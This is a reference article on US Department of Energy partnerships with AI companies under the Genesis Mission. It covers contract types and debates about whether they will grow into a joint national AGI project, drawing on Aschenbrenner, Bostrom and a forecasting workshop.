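# Public-Private AI Partnerships at US National Laboratories and on Federal Land

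## National laboratories, federal sites and the contracts that let firms use them

Since 2025, the US government and leading US AI and chip companies have formed partnerships centered on the laboratories and land of the Department of Energy (DOE), which also oversees the nuclear weapons complex. Much of this work is part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. DOE leads the mission, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, is its director.

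The companies bring models, chips and people. According to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*, Google DeepMind offered scientists at all 17 national laboratories faster access to its AI models and agents for science. OpenAI had already installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico that researchers from the nuclear weapons laboratories share. It had also taken part in an event where more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models available at the time) on problems from their own fields. In *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), OpenAI notes that developers get structured feedback from the scientists in return, and that this feedback informs later systems.

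The government contributes supercomputers, scientific data, land and the power to grant security clearances. It also chooses the goals, which are national challenges in energy, basic science and national security, ranging from fusion power to the supply of critical materials. According to a Department of Energy presentation, the department's supercomputers have a combined speed of more than four zettaflops (four thousand billion billion low-precision calculations a second) and use about 230 megawatts of power. The department also offers weapons expertise. It tests AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

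The computers' value to an AI company is open to doubt. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who left a laboratory computing center for Microsoft, argues in his working notes that industry leads in AI research, infrastructure and talent, and that 50 megawatts seems large to the government but not to industry. He still sees a role for the government in AI for science and in trustworthiness, safety and security. If he is right, the data, classified problems and land are what a firm would struggle to find elsewhere.

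### How a national laboratory works

The Energy Department funds 17 national laboratories, which are large research centers, and hires outside organizations to run all but one. Federal employees run the exception, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The other 16 are legally federally funded research and development centers, which private organizations operate to meet a long-term research need that the government cannot meet as well by other means, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*. Ten of the laboratories belong to the department's Office of Science. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons.

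The arrangement is usually called "government-owned, contractor-operated". At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, the contractor is the University of California. Under the Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231*, the department supplies the land, buildings, utilities and equipment, which the government owns or leases. The university employs the scientists and manages the laboratory day to day. In *Section C*, the contract's work statement, the university agrees to carry out the missions that the department assigns.

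The model comes from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb. The government owned the site at Los Alamos and asked the University of California to staff and manage it. As the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains, many people at the time thought federal rules made it hard to recruit scientists, and contractors are exempt from many of those rules, including limits on pay and hiring. Congress kept the model in peacetime through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

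The Department of Energy pays the contractors that run its laboratories fees that average less than 3.5 percent of operating costs, and less than 1 percent at the Office of Science laboratories. It can replace a contractor without closing the laboratory, though some have stayed for decades. Stanford University has held the contract for SLAC, a particle accelerator laboratory in California, since 1962, and the research institute Battelle has held the one for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory since 1965. The department had never opened either contract to competition as of the list in the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*.

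An AI company that wants to do research with Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee signs an agreement with UT-Battelle, the company that runs the lab. UT-Battelle's contract with the Department of Energy gives it the authority to sign. The memorandums widely reported in December 2025 were with the department itself.

### The agreements, from loosest to tightest

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written statement that the parties intend to cooperate. The Department of Energy announced MOUs with 24 organizations on December 18, 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Qualifying was fairly easy. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), each organization had either expressed interest in response to a public request for information or already had a related project. OpenAI describes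 its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and a path toward "potential follow-on agreements", which would define any project. Either side can withdraw from an MOU, which usually requires no payment and leaves the ownership of inventions to later contracts.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract under which a laboratory and a firm do research together. The model text attached to the Department of Energy's 2016 order, *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*, shows the usual terms. The department replaced that order in August 2026 and now keeps its standard agreements in a separate guide, so details may have changed. Under the model text, each side states its estimated contribution, and the government's share depends on available funding. The firm may pay for some or all of the laboratory's work, but the department does not pay the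 firm.

Each side has the first option to own what its own people invent. The firm can also take an exclusive license to the laboratory's inventions, at a reasonable price, within a field of use that the two agree on in advance. For example, if an Oak Ridge engineer invents a cooling method while working with a chip company, UT-Battelle can patent it, the chip company can buy the exclusive right to use it in a field such as data centers, and the government can use it permanently and free of charge for its own purposes. The government also holds march-in rights, which let it, under certain conditions, require the owner to license an invention to others. Products that embody the results must be substantially made in the United States. Either party can leave on written notice, and each then pays its share of the costs.

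The Department of Energy's current order, *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026), loosens several conditions of the 2016 order it replaced. The 2016 order required a firm to contribute more than money or equipment. Now the contribution can be funds, personnel, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property "or other resources", so a firm could probably qualify with model access or computing credits. Where statute allows, the parties can keep commercially valuable results from the public for up to 30 years, up from five. Laboratories can also get a general scope of work approved once and then sign individual projects under it without returning to the department each time. This option now extends to classified work, which the old order excluded, if the responsible security official approves. These changes should make the agreements quicker to sign and more attractive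 to AI companies, but somewhat less transparent.

In a strategic partnership project, the department's term for paid work for others, the firm is a customer, called the sponsor. The Department of Energy's *Terms governing Strategic Partnership Projects* require the sponsor to reimburse the full cost. The department's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) prohibits work that would harm its own programs at the site or put the laboratory in direct competition with American companies. Under Fermilab's *Strategic Partnership Project Agreement* (2023), a model contract from the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, the sponsor pays in advance for the first billing cycle and for 60 days beyond it. The laboratory promises its best efforts and may stop once the work exceeds the original cost estimate. Either side can end the contract on notice, but the sponsor then owes the laboratory's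 costs, including those of winding the work down, up to the agreed total.

In return for paying the full cost, the customer gets a stronger claim to the results. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Partnering & Funding Mechanisms*, inventions typically go to the sponsor if it is a US entity paying with private money, and to the laboratory if the sponsor is foreign or is passing on federal funds. Fermilab settles patent rights case by case. A company that mainly wants to own the results therefore has some reason to pay the full cost and forgo collaboration.

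Department orders like these bind a laboratory's operator through its contract. Fermilab's contract incorporated both new orders on August 18, 2026, 13 days after the department approved them.

In a procurement contract, the government, or a laboratory contractor spending government funds, pays a firm for a computer or a service. The seller has to deliver and cannot end the contract just by giving notice, but federal contracts normally let the government cancel for its own convenience and settle the seller's costs. The seller keeps its rights in the commercial products it sells. For inventions from publicly funded research, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets small businesses and nonprofits keep title, while a large company may need a waiver from the Department of Energy, according to the department's guidance on subcontracts.

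A land lease is the hardest arrangement to leave. According to a Department of Energy rulemaking notice, the statute that created the department allows it to sign leases as well as contracts. The department has announced plans to work with private developers on AI data centers and power plants on its land. In a typical ground lease, the developer pays rent and finances what it builds. A firm that runs its own models in its own building owes the department no share of its inventions. Either party's right to leave depends on the lease, but a company that has built a data center and a power plant cannot take them with it, and the government cannot easily reclaim the land before the term ends.

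One company can hold several of these agreements at once, so the word "partner" in an announcement gives little idea of what anybody owes.

### Three meanings of "consortium"

People use "consortium" for bodies with very different powers. The loosest kind coordinates its members' efforts but leaves each in charge of its own money, machines and staff. The Genesis Mission Consortium, which firms and universities have been able to join since February 2026, appears to be this kind, based on the Department of Energy's description. According to the department's presentation, members "intend to contribute" computing power, expertise, AI tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of their models) or other in-kind support, meaning goods and services in place of cash.

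Members of a joint venture go further by putting assets into a separate company that they own together, whose managers can use those assets without asking each owner again. UT-Battelle is a joint venture of the University of Tennessee and Battelle, although the government owns the laboratory it runs. A similar AI joint venture would hold chips, data centers or trained models contributed by several rival firms.

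A chartered consortium needs its own act of Congress, which gives it a legal mandate, a governing board and separate capital. The usual example is the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress authorized in 1962 to build and run satellite communications. Telephone companies and the public bought its shares, and the president appointed a minority of its directors.

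### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 14, 2025: President Biden signs an executive order to open federal land to AI data centers.
- July 2025: The Energy Department names four of its sites for private data centers and power projects.
- November 24, 2025: President Trump signs the order that creates the Genesis Mission.
- December 18, 2025: The department announces MOUs with 24 organizations.
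- February 2026: The Genesis Mission Consortium launches.
- July 22, 2026: The department selects nearly 300 first projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).
- July 22, 2026: The department counts more than $800 million in partner commitments, a figure on its page for the program, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).
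- August 5, 2026: The department approves new rules for cooperative research and for paid work.
- October 8, 2026: Eighteen further awards bring the first-year total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).
- October 8, 2026: Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others commit $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, reports Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.
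- November 20, 2026: Gil's rebuttal of reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission appears in an article by Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

The rest of this reference covers where these arrangements could lead. They could remain separate contracts, many of them easy to leave. They could also grow into a single body of firms chartered by Congress, as COMSAT was for satellites, or the government could take control of AI companies by some other route.

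## The view that the partnerships will grow into one joint national project

Some people expect the leading AI companies and the US government to pool their work as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at nearly all economically important mental work. If they are right, the Genesis Mission's memorandums and research agreements may be an early, loose form of a much closer collaboration.

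The best-known version of this view predates the mission and comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund. He published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. According to Fortune (2025), he wanted it to alert American elites as the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alerted them to the Soviet Union. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also calls the project the only sane option.

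### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument starts from the military importance of superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans. Aschenbrenner expects it soon after AGI, because AI systems would take over AI research and make a decade of progress in a year. He thinks a lead of a few months could then decide a war, and that today's American weapons will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He therefore puts AI in the same category as nuclear weapons, though he accepts that it will have civilian uses, as nuclear technology did. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The rest of Aschenbrenner's argument would be much weaker if AI turned out to be more like electricity.

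A second step in Aschenbrenner's argument is that China could steal the weights of American models, along with the research ideas behind them. A model's weights are the numbers that make it work, and anyone who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner argues that a private company probably cannot keep out a major state that makes the theft its top priority. Good enough security would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work inside rooms built for classified material, limits on leaving the job and physical protection for data centers. Companies would need the intelligence agencies' help with much of this. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is, in a sense, reason enough for a government project, and that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI labs could well prompt one.

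Another reason to expect a joint project is the size of the undertaking. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that AI had become an industrial process that needs new power plants and soon new chip factories, as well as code. In his essay, the project builds a trillion-dollar computing cluster and Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives this some support. It estimates that merely putting computing power under one organization would bring the growth of AI training forward by about a year, and that a national project could do more while costing less per year, as a share of the economy, than NASA did during the Apollo program.

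This step is weaker now that private investors are paying for so much themselves. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4 percent of US GDP at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year in today's economy. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Stargate, a single private data center project, had commitments of roughly that much a year. Companies may still want the government's help with land, permits and power, but it is less obvious that they need its money.

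Aschenbrenner cares as much about who commands superintelligence as about secrecy. He thinks the head of a private company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and that an unvetted employee could go rogue without anyone noticing. He trusts the courts, the Constitution and military norms, which have restrained the government for a very long time, more than the special governance structures that AI companies invent for themselves. His argument has a gap, because AI could weaken one of the checks he lists, that generals refuse illegal orders. He says in a footnote that a rebellious chief executive would not need employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them, and a president in charge of the same systems might not need the generals for the same reason.

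Competition also makes it hard for companies to be careful. Aschenbrenner imagines a moment when safety tests look ambiguous, a three-month delay might settle the matter, and intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. A company with close rivals at home could hardly risk waiting, while a merged project could use part of its lead to work on safety. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow in a year when the facts change every week. He is not confident that a government project would cope, but he thinks startups acting alone would probably do worse.

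Aschenbrenner expects the change to come late and then very fast. He compares it to the spring of 2020, when the US went within weeks from playing down COVID-19 to shutting down and spending trillions of dollars. He also compares it to the atomic bomb project. Einstein wrote to the president about the bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. For AI, Aschenbrenner expects a frightening demonstration or a spy scandal to help convince officials, scientists and executives.

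The labs would then merge "voluntarily", a word Aschenbrenner puts in quotation marks, which suggests that they could not really refuse. He compares the step to the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Cloud companies, AI labs and the government would set up a joint venture through a defense contract or something similar. The companies might stay private, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are, but the venture would function as a national security project. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reads this as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. Aschenbrenner says it need not be literal nationalization, though it might be. He expects Congress to take part, because of the money involved and as a check on the project, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials.

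In return, the companies could develop civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing did when it used technology from its bombers in the 707 airliner. This makes a merger somewhat easier to imagine, since shareholders could still expect to profit.

### What had come about by December 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and money have done well. He predicted that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defense budget by 2027, that Chinese spies would target AI companies, that AI would hurt traditional software firms, and that it would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. Stephen Witt of *The New Yorker*, quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026), concluded in November 2026 that all of this had happened.

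The expert consensus that Aschenbrenner expected is also forming. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes growing fear that AI will soon be able to train its successors without human help, perhaps by summer 2027. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that his own date for superintelligence has moved from 2030 to 2028.

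His prediction that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027 seems roughly right. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June 2026 when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and security, OpenAI published a plan for federal rules, OpenAI's chief executive met congressional leaders, and a bipartisan draft bill was in circulation. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, by August the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models using unspecified criteria. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called this a de facto licensing system.

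The government has become heavily involved as a gatekeeper, but the merger has not happened and the leading labs are still rivals. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. The listing probably makes a merger harder, because the company now answers to many more shareholders, who would expect a good price. In a letter to his investors, Aschenbrenner backs Anthropic, one of the labs that would join the national project described in his essay. In June 2026 US officials were considering public stakes in AI companies, according to Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026), but a stake in each company would not combine their work.

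Congress has not appropriated trillions of dollars for a joint project. The largest comparable sum is the just over $5 billion that federal agencies committed to 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That is about 0.5 percent of one trillion dollars, and it pays for AI in scientific research. There is also no sign that a few hundred top researchers from the labs are moving to a secure site.

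Aschenbrenner's prediction runs to 2028, and he expected little to happen at first and then a great deal at once, so it is too early to say that he was wrong. Still, the alarm he predicted has arrived, and so far it has led to rules and blocked releases rather than a merger. The companies are not asking for a merger either. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework and a stronger federal center for testing AI models. The claim that alarm would lead to a merger now looks like the weakest step in his argument.

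### Security help and an Operation Warp Speed for AI

Others have made Aschenbrenner's security argument without the rest of his forecast. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models' weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the US. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project for AGI in its 2024 report.

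This evidence supports government help with security, but it does not obviously support a merger, since intelligence agencies could vet staff and inspect data centers at several separate companies, much as the government already sets security rules for defense contractors. A supporter of merging could reply that if five labs have similar models, spies can steal from the one with the worst security, and that guarding one project well may be easier than guarding five. But a single project also puts everything worth stealing in one place. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project is likely or desirable, and warns that a careless one could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

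The Energy Department already has guarded sites and can grant security clearances. A company that wants protection from a foreign intelligence service could get some of it by working at those sites through a partnership, without merging with another organization.

A looser model is Operation Warp Speed, the federal partnership with drug companies that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. The government helped pay for several competing vaccines, and the companies stayed separate. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a think tank's memo to the president from January 2025, proposes several AGI programs in parallel. One would build a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, under a general officer, as in Warp Speed. According to the memo, AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did, so the country can afford more than one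 attempt. Aschenbrenner reasons nearly the opposite, that the cost of chips and power pushes everyone into a single project.

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, made a similar case in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). Laye wants the government to define advanced AI and set tests for it, fund a few ambitious projects at public laboratories and startups, coordinate computing power, and protect the work from foreign spies. Laye is certain that under such a program, an AI able to speed up AI research tenfold would arrive within a year. That seems far too confident, because the article doesn't estimate how much coordination would add to what the companies already do.

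The Genesis Mission began less than five months later and has some features Laye asked for, such as a list of national goals and shared computing. But it has no program to build AGI, and the companies do that work on their own.

### The forecasting workshop

Aschenbrenner, Laye and the commission are all advocates. The most careful attempt to estimate the probability of a joint national project comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, published before July 2025, Anderson-Samways and Delaney report the results of a three-hour online workshop they ran for the institute.

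The organizers drew up a list of 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy. Between them, the policy experts had worked in the Defense Department, an Energy Department national laboratory, the Central Intelligence Agency, an intelligence research agency and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies. Five of the 11 participants agreed to be named: Vidur Kapur, Brodi Kotila, David Manheim, Dewey Murdick and Philipp Schoenegger.

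Each participant first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then read one another's pseudonymous answers, looked at data on past technologies, discussed their disagreements and gave final forecasts. They did not have to agree, and the organizers averaged the results.

The forecasts concern AIR-10, an AI that makes leading AI research teams ten times as fast at improving algorithms and model designs. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI released after 2022 and others one week with the new system. The system would qualify if judges who did not know which teams had used it found the work equally good. The definition excludes work on better chips and the engineering of large training runs.

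A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop developing the system and acquired a copy of the finished model to use as it saw fit. A company's project would not have counted if the president received daily reports on the training run and could halt it, but the government never got the model. Nor would it have counted if a law only made companies hand over a copy of any militarily important model after they had built it.

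All of the forecasts also assume that someone in the US builds the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035. If the chance of that is 80 percent, for instance, a 34 percent forecast falls to about 27 percent.

#### The past cases

The organizers gave participants data on 35 American innovations in five groups. The government had led:

- 78 percent of megaprojects, which cost more than 0.1 percent of GDP
- 63 percent of ambitious science and engineering projects
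- 57 percent of technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses
- 40 percent of general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy
- 23 percent of historically important AI systems

AI belongs in all five groups, so the base rate depends heavily on which group matters most. A statistical tool that treated the groups as equally informative gave a 59 percent chance of a government-led project, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 88 percent. The organizers left out technologies that were not purely American, such as electricity, railways and the automobile. Private inventors and companies did much of the work on these, so leaving them out may make government leadership look more common than it was.

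#### The results

Participants' final estimates were well below the tool's figure. On average, they gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AIR-10. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. Participants also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. The average range was 11 to 61 percent.

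They divided the 34 percent among five kinds of project:

| Kind of project | Chance overall | Share of government-led cases |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium: the government coordinates two or more labs in one project | 14% | 41% |
| Single contractor: one company agrees to build the system for the government | 9% | 26% |
| Government lab: one government laboratory does all the work | 4% | 12% |
| Nationalized firm: a company starts and a government lab finishes | 4% | 12% |
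| Legal compulsion: the government forces one company to do the work | 3% | 9% |

The chance of a government-led project is 34 percent, and a consortium is its most likely form, at 14 percent. If the government does lead, the chance of a consortium is therefore about 41 percent. The chance that the government does not lead is 66 percent, almost five times the overall chance of a consortium.

Four participants favored a consortium because the government would not want to pick a winner and would rather draw on expertise from several companies. One said that a consortium might need coordination more than public money, so Congress would not have to approve a huge budget. Another mentioned OpenAI's promise that if a safety-minded rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. But two thought that the companies' rivalry would make cooperation difficult,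 and two doubted that the Trump administration would want to coordinate a large public-private effort.

More general doubts kept the figure from going above 34 percent. Four participants thought the government would prefer to support private companies, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan. Three expected the government to acquire a system after a company had finished it. The main reason for a higher figure, given by three participants, was that the government could be pushed into a project of its own if China seemed to be catching up.

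If a government-led project built the first AIR-10, participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it, and a 54 percent chance that a civilian body such as the Energy Department would. Those who favored the Energy Department cited its supercomputers and its experience with the contractors that run its laboratories.

#### How much weight the numbers can bear

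Laye read the workshop as confirmation that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible. The workshop's estimates support neither this reading nor Aschenbrenner's near certainty that there will be one. Anderson-Samways and Delaney give the Manhattan Project as an example of a consortium, and the workshop's one-in-seven chance of a consortium is well worth planning for. In early 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI" at 13 percent, lower than the workshop's estimate, though its question used a different definition.

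The workshop had only eleven participants. If one of them had said 60 percent instead of 10, the average would have risen by about four and a half points, so the difference between 14 and 9 percent means little. The discussion changed few minds, and participants' first answers closely predicted their final ones. The organizers found only limited evidence that this kind of exercise is accurate over many years. The workshop is useful mainly for showing that informed people found both a private and a government-led outcome quite possible, and for ranking the forms that government leadership might take.

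The workshop also took place before the Genesis Mission, so it cannot show whether the agreements with 24 organizations, or the consortium that followed, have made a joint project more likely. The doubt that the Trump administration would be willing to coordinate companies looks weaker now. Yet the Genesis Mission would not count as government-led development under the workshop's rules, because the companies still decide when to train their models and keep control of them. Blocking a model's release would not count either, because the government would not be directing the training or acquiring the model.

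Faster progress in AI raises the estimate by making the condition, an American AIR-10 by 2035, easier to satisfy, but lowers it by leaving less time to organize a government project. Several participants gave short timelines as a reason for lower forecasts. AIR-10 may also be the wrong milestone for this question. Some participants thought officials would pay little attention to a tool that speeds up AI research, and would act only when a later system was plainly dangerous or militarily useful. In that case, a private company could build the first AIR-10 and still end up in a national project a year later.

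### From a joint project to a charter from Congress

The idea of a COMSAT-type charter for the Genesis Mission's partners is an extrapolation from the arguments above, and no named author appears to have proposed it. Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture and a role for Congress, but he has a defense contract in mind and leaves the details for later. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closer on one point, recommending that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or stop the training of new models. But that board would oversee a project under direct government control, and the proposal does not make the companies shareholders. A separate proposal would model an international AGI project on Intelsat, the satellite organization that COMSAT helped create, but it is not a plan for the Genesis partners.

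The workshop's 14 percent is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of such a charter. The workshop's consortium could be any two labs under government direction, with or without a law, a board or shared capital, and the military could control it. If the odds of civilian control are the same for a consortium as for other government-led projects, the chance of a civilian consortium is 7 or 8 percent, and one with its own act of Congress would be even less likely.

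On the other hand, a company like COMSAT might not count as government-led. Presidential appointees were a minority on COMSAT's board, and an AI company with a similar board could decide for itself when to train a model and who could use it. The workshop would then have placed it in the other 66 percent, along with companies that the government does not direct.

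## The views that they will stay contracts, or that the state will take control another way

Many people doubt that the partnerships will grow into a joint project. Some expect them to remain contracts for science and infrastructure. Others expect the government to gain control or part ownership of the leading AI companies without bringing them together in one body.

### The case that these are science contracts

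The Energy Department presents the Genesis Mission as a science program. Its stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, not to build AGI. In *Can AI Accelerate Scientific Discovery?*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, Darío Gil describes a platform that combines AI, supercomputing and quantum technology to speed up discovery. The department did promise to "Advance Super Intelligence" in the title of its October 2026 announcement of new awards, but the awards went to research projects, so this was probably a slogan and not a change of plan.

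The best argument that the partnerships will stay contracts is that science does not require a merger. A fusion researcher needs access to an AI company's model and perhaps a research agreement. It makes no difference to her whether the company shares a board with its rivals, and she may well prefer to compare several competing models. The current exchange of models for feedback does not push the parties toward shared ownership or a charter from Congress.

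A skeptic could answer that government programs often expand beyond their original purpose. The Energy Department already does classified weapons work, and if AI became decisive in war, officials could start from existing contracts, cleared staff and guarded sites.

That is possible, but officials who wanted a say over AI companies in 2026 used other means. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), the Commerce Department imposed export controls that briefly forced Anthropic to disable two models, and the administration pressed OpenAI to stagger the release of another. Neither step depended on the Genesis agreements. This supports the view that the agreements will stay contracts, but it weakens the case that the companies will stay independent.

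### Thierer's argument for leaving AI to competition

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer argues against any public ownership. He groups outright state ownership with milder arrangements such as equity stakes and profit sharing, because he thinks they all assume that AI is too important to leave to competition.

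Thierer sees markets as a way of finding out what works. Companies try different products and methods, many fail, and everyone learns partly from the failures. If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and Thierer expects innovation to suffer as a result. He would address AI's dangers through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

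His argument barely applies to the current Genesis Mission. Energy Department officials choose research projects, but they signed memorandums with 24 organizations at once and did not favor one AI lab over the others. His criticism would apply more to a company like COMSAT, because Congress would be giving it a privileged position in a field that already has strong competitors.

Bostrom (2025), who also prefers private development, raises the best objection to Thierer. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he warns that ordinary rule-making alone could not keep pace if AI improved very quickly. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which needs commanders who can use their judgment as well as a book of regulations. Thierer could reply that owning shares would not make officials any quicker or better informed, which seems right. His case is stronger against public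 ownership than against emergency powers to stop a dangerous release.

### Bostrom's widely owned company

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more ordinary companies build AGI and that people and governments all over the world buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the situation in June 2025 already roughly resembled this model, so much of his advice is to stay close to it.

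He gives the example of a US company called AGI Corp, which sells three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class. The company could restrict the others to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and reserve some of the shares with the most votes for founders. A single foreign country might own up to 20 percent. The US government could still block unsafe products, stop work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards, and insist on vetting its technical staff.

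In return, the government would pledge not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Since a later president could break this pledge, Bostrom suggests ways to deter seizure. The company could put some of its data centers abroad. It could also give cryptographic keys to a group of countries, and the data centers would stop running if too few of those countries kept sending approval.

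Bostrom's main reason is that property law is old and well tested, whereas a new institution for AGI would have to prove itself under extreme pressure. Wide ownership would also give influential people a personal reason to defend the company's independence. Foreign rivals could expect some of the profits, which might make them slightly less desperate to win a race.

He adds that a project owned by the US alone would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. On a common scale of inequality, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, he puts a project owned equally by all Americans at 0.96. His rough estimate for world stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. This comparison deserves little weight because the gap is small and could shrink or disappear if Americans bought most of the shares.

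National security is the hardest problem for the model. A government that thinks AGI will decide wars will want full access to it, and may not tolerate foreign shareholders. Bostrom replies that the US already buys most of its advanced weapons from private companies such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. It usually owns no shares in these companies, but it controls them closely. It is their main customer, grants their security clearances, limits what they can tell foreigners and posts its own staff in their plants. It can also use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put its orders ahead of everyone else's.

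This is a good reply to the claim that the government would need to own an AGI company, but a weaker argument that the company would stay independent, as Bostrom largely admits. An AGI company would employ few people relative to its value, might earn enormous profits and could be blamed for mass job losses, so politicians would find it a more tempting target than Boeing. He also accepts that very fast progress might require officials inside the company or a permanent oversight board, which could turn into "soft nationalization".

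Since he wrote, Anthropic's stock market listing has opened one of the leading labs to ordinary investors, as he would want. But the export controls on its models showed that Washington can cut off foreigners' access to them at short notice, and shares in AGI might not reassure a foreign government much if it could lose access to the AGI itself.

Bostrom's model does not rule out a charter from Congress. He takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or many, and says the US could license a single company and push the rest to merge into it, provided that investment stayed open to the world. He is less favorable to Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite body in which countries held shares and voted roughly according to their investment and use. He likes its commercial side but thinks private owners would make it harder for the host country to seize the assets.

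### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that the US government would take control of AI companies gradually, through many separate legal powers. They call this soft nationalization. They present it as a prediction and do not recommend it.

Cheng and Katzke share Leopold Aschenbrenner's concern about military power, but they think a single government project is unlikely. Several companies that own AI labs were already worth more than $1 trillion each, and the labs were tightly connected to the rest of their businesses. American policymakers also tend to credit competition for the country's lead in technology. Cheng and Katzke therefore expect officials to use whichever powers address the latest security concern, and to consider a full takeover only as a last resort.

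Each power comes in weaker and stronger forms. These are some of their examples:

| What the government wants to influence | A weak form | A strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Data on usage and incidents | Permanent officials inside the lab |
| Management | Government advisers | Government approval or choice of key executives |
| Research | One-off contracts | Compulsory transfer of key teams to a federal agency |
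| Development | Reports on major training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
| Customers | A list of major customers | A federal agency as the only distributor |

The Genesis Mission fits near the weak end of the research row, because Cheng and Katzke put joint research programs one step above one-off contracts and well below transferring whole teams to a federal agency. On their account, the partnerships are one lever among many and probably not the most important.

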